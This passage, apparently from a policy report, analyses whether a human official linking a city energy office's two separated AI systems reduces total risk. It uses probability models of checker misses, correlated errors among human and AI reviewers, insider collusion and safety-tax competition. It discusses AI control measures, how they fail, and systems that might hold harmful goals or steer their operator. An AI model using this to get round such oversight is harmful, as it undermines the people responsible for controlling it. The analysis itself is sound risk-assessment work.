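Even then, a European city's energy office might escape it. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. The technical system writes control software but doesn't run the grid, so a lawyer could argue that it is a design tool, not a safety component. The strategic system only gives policy advice, so it probably fits the definition even less. To keep the official in place, the city's own rules would have to require the official to read the whole memo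 and write the specification personally, because a rule that required only human approval would allow every change in the table above.

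## Does total risk fall, or does it only change form?

A rule that keeps a human between the two systems also leaves one person with access to both systems' abilities. The official who prevents some accidents could also cause other harm, so the city has to count these risks together.

The answer also depends on what the city would do otherwise. It could run one general AI agent that plans, designs and acts. It could connect its two restricted systems with software. Or it could keep people between the systems but divide the official's authority among several people.

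| | One general agent | Two systems joined by software | Two systems joined by one person | Two systems joined by several people with divided authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous failure | High: one system has the plan, the means and the ability to act | High: the software forwards whatever its checks miss | Medium: a person can refuse, but overlooks some dangers | Medium to low: a second reader catches part of what the first overlooks |
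| Misuse | Medium: many staff may have access, but the agent may recognise a harmful purpose | Medium to high: many may have access, and neither system sees the whole purpose | High: one person can combine everything without an accomplice | Low if all must agree, high if any one can act alone |
| Steering of the operator | Medium: no operator stands between systems, but users still follow its advice | Low for people, though one system can influence the other directly | High: a single reader is the only route to the technical system | Medium: several people must be convinced, but one memo may convince them all |
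| Speed | Very high: nothing waits for a person | High: messages cross in seconds | Low: each cycle waits for reading and rewriting | Very low: each cycle waits for the slowest reader |
| Ease of removing the human step | Nothing to remove | Already removed | Easy: software can take over one task at a time | Harder: several people would notice, though the higher cost is a stronger motive |

These entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and the misuse row is the least certain. If forty people in an office can use a general agent, any of them could misuse it. Making one operator the only link between separate systems leaves one person who could do so, but that person faces fewer obstacles.

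### Ten harmful combinations

A simple model shows how good an operator has to be. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that *n* harmful combinations reach the official over several years, and that the official catches each with probability *c*. If the catches are independent of one another, the chance that at least one combination gets through is:

P(at least one) = 1 − *c*^*n*

An official who catches 90% of combinations has a 65% chance of missing at least one out of ten. An official who catches 99% has about a 10% chance. Most of the reviewers in the experiments on checking caught less than 90%.

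The number of combinations matters as much as the official's skill, and a slow office produces fewer combinations. In the earlier timing example, a working day had room for 14 cycles with the official and 160 without, or 3,500 and 40,000 over 250 working days. If one cycle in 1,000 produces a harmful combination, an official who catches 90% of them lets through 0.35 a year on average. An automated check that catches 99% lets through 0.40, because it faces about eleven times as many. The two offices are about equally dangerous, but the faster one also finishes about eleven times as much work. The official's slowness is a safety gain only if most of that extra work has little value.

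### Adding a second checker

If two officials each catch 90% of combinations and their mistakes are independent, both miss a given combination only 1% of the time. Hiring the second official therefore cuts the risk of missing at least one of ten combinations from 65% to about 10%.

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate what happens when human mistakes are not independent. A widely used handbook from 1983 sets out five levels of dependence between one human failure and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one formula, which can be written as:

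P(second fails, given that the first failed) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

Here *k* is the ordinary failure rate for the second action and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The handbook sets *a* at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Applied to two officials who each miss 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Dependence | Second official misses what the first missed | Both miss | At least one of ten gets through |
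|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% | 21% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% | 43% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 65% |

The handbook documented no basis for its five levels of dependence. Yang and Park estimated dependence from students running a simulated nuclear plant, and for eight pairs of actions they got values from 20% to 100%, all above the "moderate" level. Each estimate comes from only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both, so the results are weak evidence about dependence between two officials.

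Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which double-checking was associated with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications, 29% lower than the 2.98 for single-checking. If the second nurse had independently caught nine errors in ten, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3.

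*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes why the second check often adds little. The second nurse may simply confirm what the first one says, a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, and each may rely on the other to be careful. An earlier review it cites found only three good studies of outcomes, one of which showed a clear benefit. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, the second check was "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had been correct on an earlier day.

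### Why checkers miss the same things

Two officials who read the same memo have the same gaps in their information. If it leaves out nine of the twelve districts, a second careful reading won't reveal them. The officials may also trust the memo for the same reason. If one is persuaded by its record of forty good forecasts, a colleague who has seen that record probably will be too, especially if the first official has already recommended the memo. If every miss came from the memo, the pair would be in the bottom row of the table, and the city would gain nothing from paying a second salary.

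Officials who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some dangers are hard for everyone to see. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's classic finding that teams working independently still made correlated errors. Suppose that 80% of harmful combinations are easy to spot and 20% are hard, and that each of two officials catches all the easy ones and half the hard ones. Each official still catches 90% overall, but a hard one gets past both a quarter of the time. Together they miss 5% of all combinations, five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

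Consulting AI advisers from different companies may not restore independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better models may not fix the problem. Spiro found no sign that experienced human forecasters had picked up the models' biases, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

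A human checker may therefore be worth more than another AI, provided the checker works independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people and AI probably fail in different ways, but that someone has to measure this difference for each pair, and that a badly organised review easily destroys it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists and an AI found similar shares of cancers as first readers (84.3% and 83.6%). A radiologist then made the final decision, which caught 90.7% of cancers when the first reader was human but only 85.2% when it was the AI. The AI also raised more false alarms, so the second readers may have learned to discount its warnings.

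The city can address this by giving the second official the raw data instead of the memo, having them write down a judgement before seeing the first official's, and choosing someone from a different profession. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, recommends similar precautions for machines: different technologies, different manufacturers and physical separation.

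Jones also warns that redundancy cannot push the total risk below the risk of a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables every copy at once. Such failures typically account for about a tenth of all failures in engineering. If a tenth of each official's misses had a cause that affected every official, the chance that at least one of ten combinations gets through would be 17% with two officials, 10% with three, and only slightly lower with twenty. The share of misses with a common cause is probably higher than a tenth when all the officials depend on one strategic system.

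### Three people who could abuse the role

Adding operators makes misuse more likely or much less likely, depending on what each can do alone. Suppose each of three operators has a 1% chance of abusing the role, independently of the others. If any one can act alone, the chance of misuse is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If all three must agree, it is 0.01³, or one in a million.

The one-in-a-million figure is far too optimistic, because people recruit one another. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a worldwide survey of workplace fraud by an association of fraud examiners, found that two or more people took part in 49% of cases, and three or more in 31%. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone fraudster, $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more, perhaps partly because accomplices can get around controls that would stop one person. In the energy industry, 62% of cases involved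 more than one person. Examiners each reported the largest case they had recently investigated, which probably exaggerates how common collusion is, and some of the accomplices were suppliers or customers. Even so, groups of three should be far rarer if honesty failed independently in each person.

The model is more realistic if it includes recruitment. If there is about a 3% chance that one of the three operators starts a plot, and each of the other two would join with a probability of 20%, the chance that all three take part is about 0.12%. That is about 1,200 times higher than one in a million, but still about an eighth of the 1% risk from a single operator. Requiring agreement is therefore worthwhile even among people who influence one another. It protects much less if one manager appoints all three and can dismiss them, because a corrupt manager can choose people who will agree.

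The reasoning about AI systems in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* suggests that collusion is easier in an office of a few similar people who talk freely. The city could make collusion harder by recruiting its operators from the utility, the council and an outside regulator, and by rotating them.

Nuclear security experts have argued over whether adding people helps. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many in the United States wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire, for three reasons that Ghaffarzadegan (2008) lists in *How a System Backfires*. The first is common-mode error, as when an added guard is working for the attackers. The second is social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others. The third is overcompensation, in which a site takes more risks because it feels protected. Ghaffarzadegan's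 simulation supported two of the three. There is some basis for the worry about disloyal guards. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that more staff also make a two-person rule possible, as is routine for nuclear weapons. He also showed that Sagan's result depended heavily on how much each extra guard is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards provide no protection. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, protection never collapses, and if the reduction is 5%, protection approaches 100%. Bunn concluded that nobody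 can tell from theory alone which assumption is right.

### Dividing authority and dividing knowledge

Requiring three signatures prevents any one operator from authorizing a plan alone. But if all three operators read everything, each learns the names of the four substations and could use those names outside the office. The 3% figure applies again to harm that one person can do from memory, however many signatures a plan needs.

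Accountants deal with a similar problem through separation of duties. The employee who orders goods doesn't approve the payment or keep the books, so a fraud needs an accomplice. The energy office could let one official work only with the strategic system and another only with the technical system, while a third approves what passes between them in a narrow format. Nobody would then learn everything, but for the same reason the officials would miss the danger in the nine o'clock text message.

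Preventing deliberate misuse conflicts with catching honest mistakes, because anyone who knows enough to recognise a dangerous combination also knows enough to make it. The city has to decide which risk is larger. If a system's output could help one person kill many people, the city should probably divide the knowledge between operators and accept more mistakes. For grid software that engineers can test in one district, letting two people see everything and requiring both to sign makes more sense.

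Every extra signature also blocks more good plans. If each of three operators independently rejects 10% of good plans, the office loses 27% of them.

### Which safeguards multiply?

Drexler asked in 2015 which safety measures share a way of failing, and which a planner could treat as "probabilistic, independent, and multiplicative", so that measures that are weak alone are strong together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the difference with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many share ways of failing, particularly the cheap methods developers already use.

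The safety argument for a human link needs all six of its conditions to hold at once, whereas with safeguards of this kind, a second one still protects the city when the first fails. If each condition held with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest, all six would hold only 53% of the time. A failed condition doesn't cause a disaster by itself, but it removes the assurance that a disaster would require a human choice.

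A single cause can also make several of the conditions fail. A dishonest operator can end the separation too, and a manager who hands the official's work to software ends both the separation and the understanding.

Safeguards that don't depend on the official are much closer to Drexler's first kind. A random delay of up to half an hour, built into each household's override switch, would prevent the surge after the nine o'clock text even if nobody had foreseen it. It would work just as well if the official wanted the surge, as long as the official couldn't change the switches. Trials in one district and restarts of the technical system also help without requiring good judgement, though a dishonest official could skip them. The city would probably gain more from one safeguard like the delay than from a third person reading the same memo.

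### Lost benefits and rivals

A human link delays useful work, and some of that work saves lives. Suppose the link reduces the yearly chance of a grid disaster that would kill 5,000 people from 0.1% to 0.04%. It saves three lives a year on average. If the delay also postpones better protection against heat waves that would have saved five lives a year, the link leads to more deaths than it prevents. If the disaster would instead kill five million people, the same reduction saves 3,000 lives a year on average, which far outweighs the five lost to the delay. A slow human step is therefore much easier to justify for the most dangerous work than for all of an office's work.

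Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, and say that a higher tax makes developers more tempted to skip the safety measures. Their extreme example is building only AI as weak as that of 2010, which would be safe but hardly anyone would accept. They think private laboratories are unlikely to adopt methods with a high safety tax because they fear falling behind, but publicly funded projects might adopt them.

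If the extra cost of a human link drives customers from a careful developer to a careless one, total risk can rise. Suppose the careful developer does 60% of the world's advanced AI work at a risk of 1 unit per share of work, and a careless rival does the other 40% at a risk of 1.5. The total is 1.2. A human link that cuts the careful developer's risk to 0.25 lowers the total to 0.75 if no customers switch. If the extra cost shrinks the developer's share to 20%, the total rises to 1.25, slightly above the original 1.2. In this example, the link reduces total risk only if the developer keeps more than 24% of the work. A rule that bound both developers would avoid this problem.

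### When the link lowers total risk

Leaving rivals and delays aside, the choice between software and one official comes down to a single comparison. Let *A* be the chance of an autonomous disaster if software joins the two systems, *d* the share of those disasters that the official prevents, and *u* the chance of serious misuse that the official's post adds. If both kinds of disaster are equally bad, total risk falls when:

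*A* × *d* > *u*

Suppose *u* is 0.5%. If *A* is 5%, the official only has to prevent one disaster in ten. If *A* is 1%, the official has to prevent half of them. If *A* is below 0.5%, even a perfect official makes the city less safe.

If ten harmful combinations arise and any one of them is enough to cause a disaster, an official with a 90% chance of catching each one will prevent the disaster only 35% of the time. A human link therefore works best where dangerous combinations are rare.

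A single human link is most likely to lower total risk when the systems may have harmful goals of their own, most of their output can be tested, few such posts exist, and the official actually does the integration. It is most likely to raise total risk when the systems are already fairly trustworthy but extremely powerful, because the official then prevents little and could do great harm. Risk can also rise through what Sagan called overcompensation, if managers trust the official so much that they install stronger systems than they otherwise would.

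The misuse term can also be negative. If the alternative is a joined system that forty employees can use, keeping the systems separate with one vetted official as the only link may reduce misuse as well as accidents. If it reduces both, the city only has to decide whether the lower risk is worth the delay.

Of the three quantities, *d* is the easiest to measure. Bunn recommended mock attacks to find out how well guards perform, and the city could similarly plant harmful combinations in its operators' work. The same test would measure how independent two officials are. If each misses 10 of 100 planted combinations, and the second misses 4 of the 10 that the first missed, Yang and Park's formula gives a dependence of 33%. The test would work only if the officials mistook the planted cases for real work, and it would provide little evidence about dangers its designers hadn't thought of.

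The misuse term is harder to estimate because serious abuse is rare in any one office. According to a 2017 interview in Stanford News, that rarity is little comfort, because events that are unlikely on any given day become very likely over the years, and every branch of the American military has had a spy, a dangerous leaker or a terrorist in its ranks. The least certain quantity is *A*, the chance that two AI systems would cause a disaster if nobody stood between them. Two people who agree on every other number here could still reach opposite conclusions about the official if one puts *A* at 10% and the other at 0.1%.
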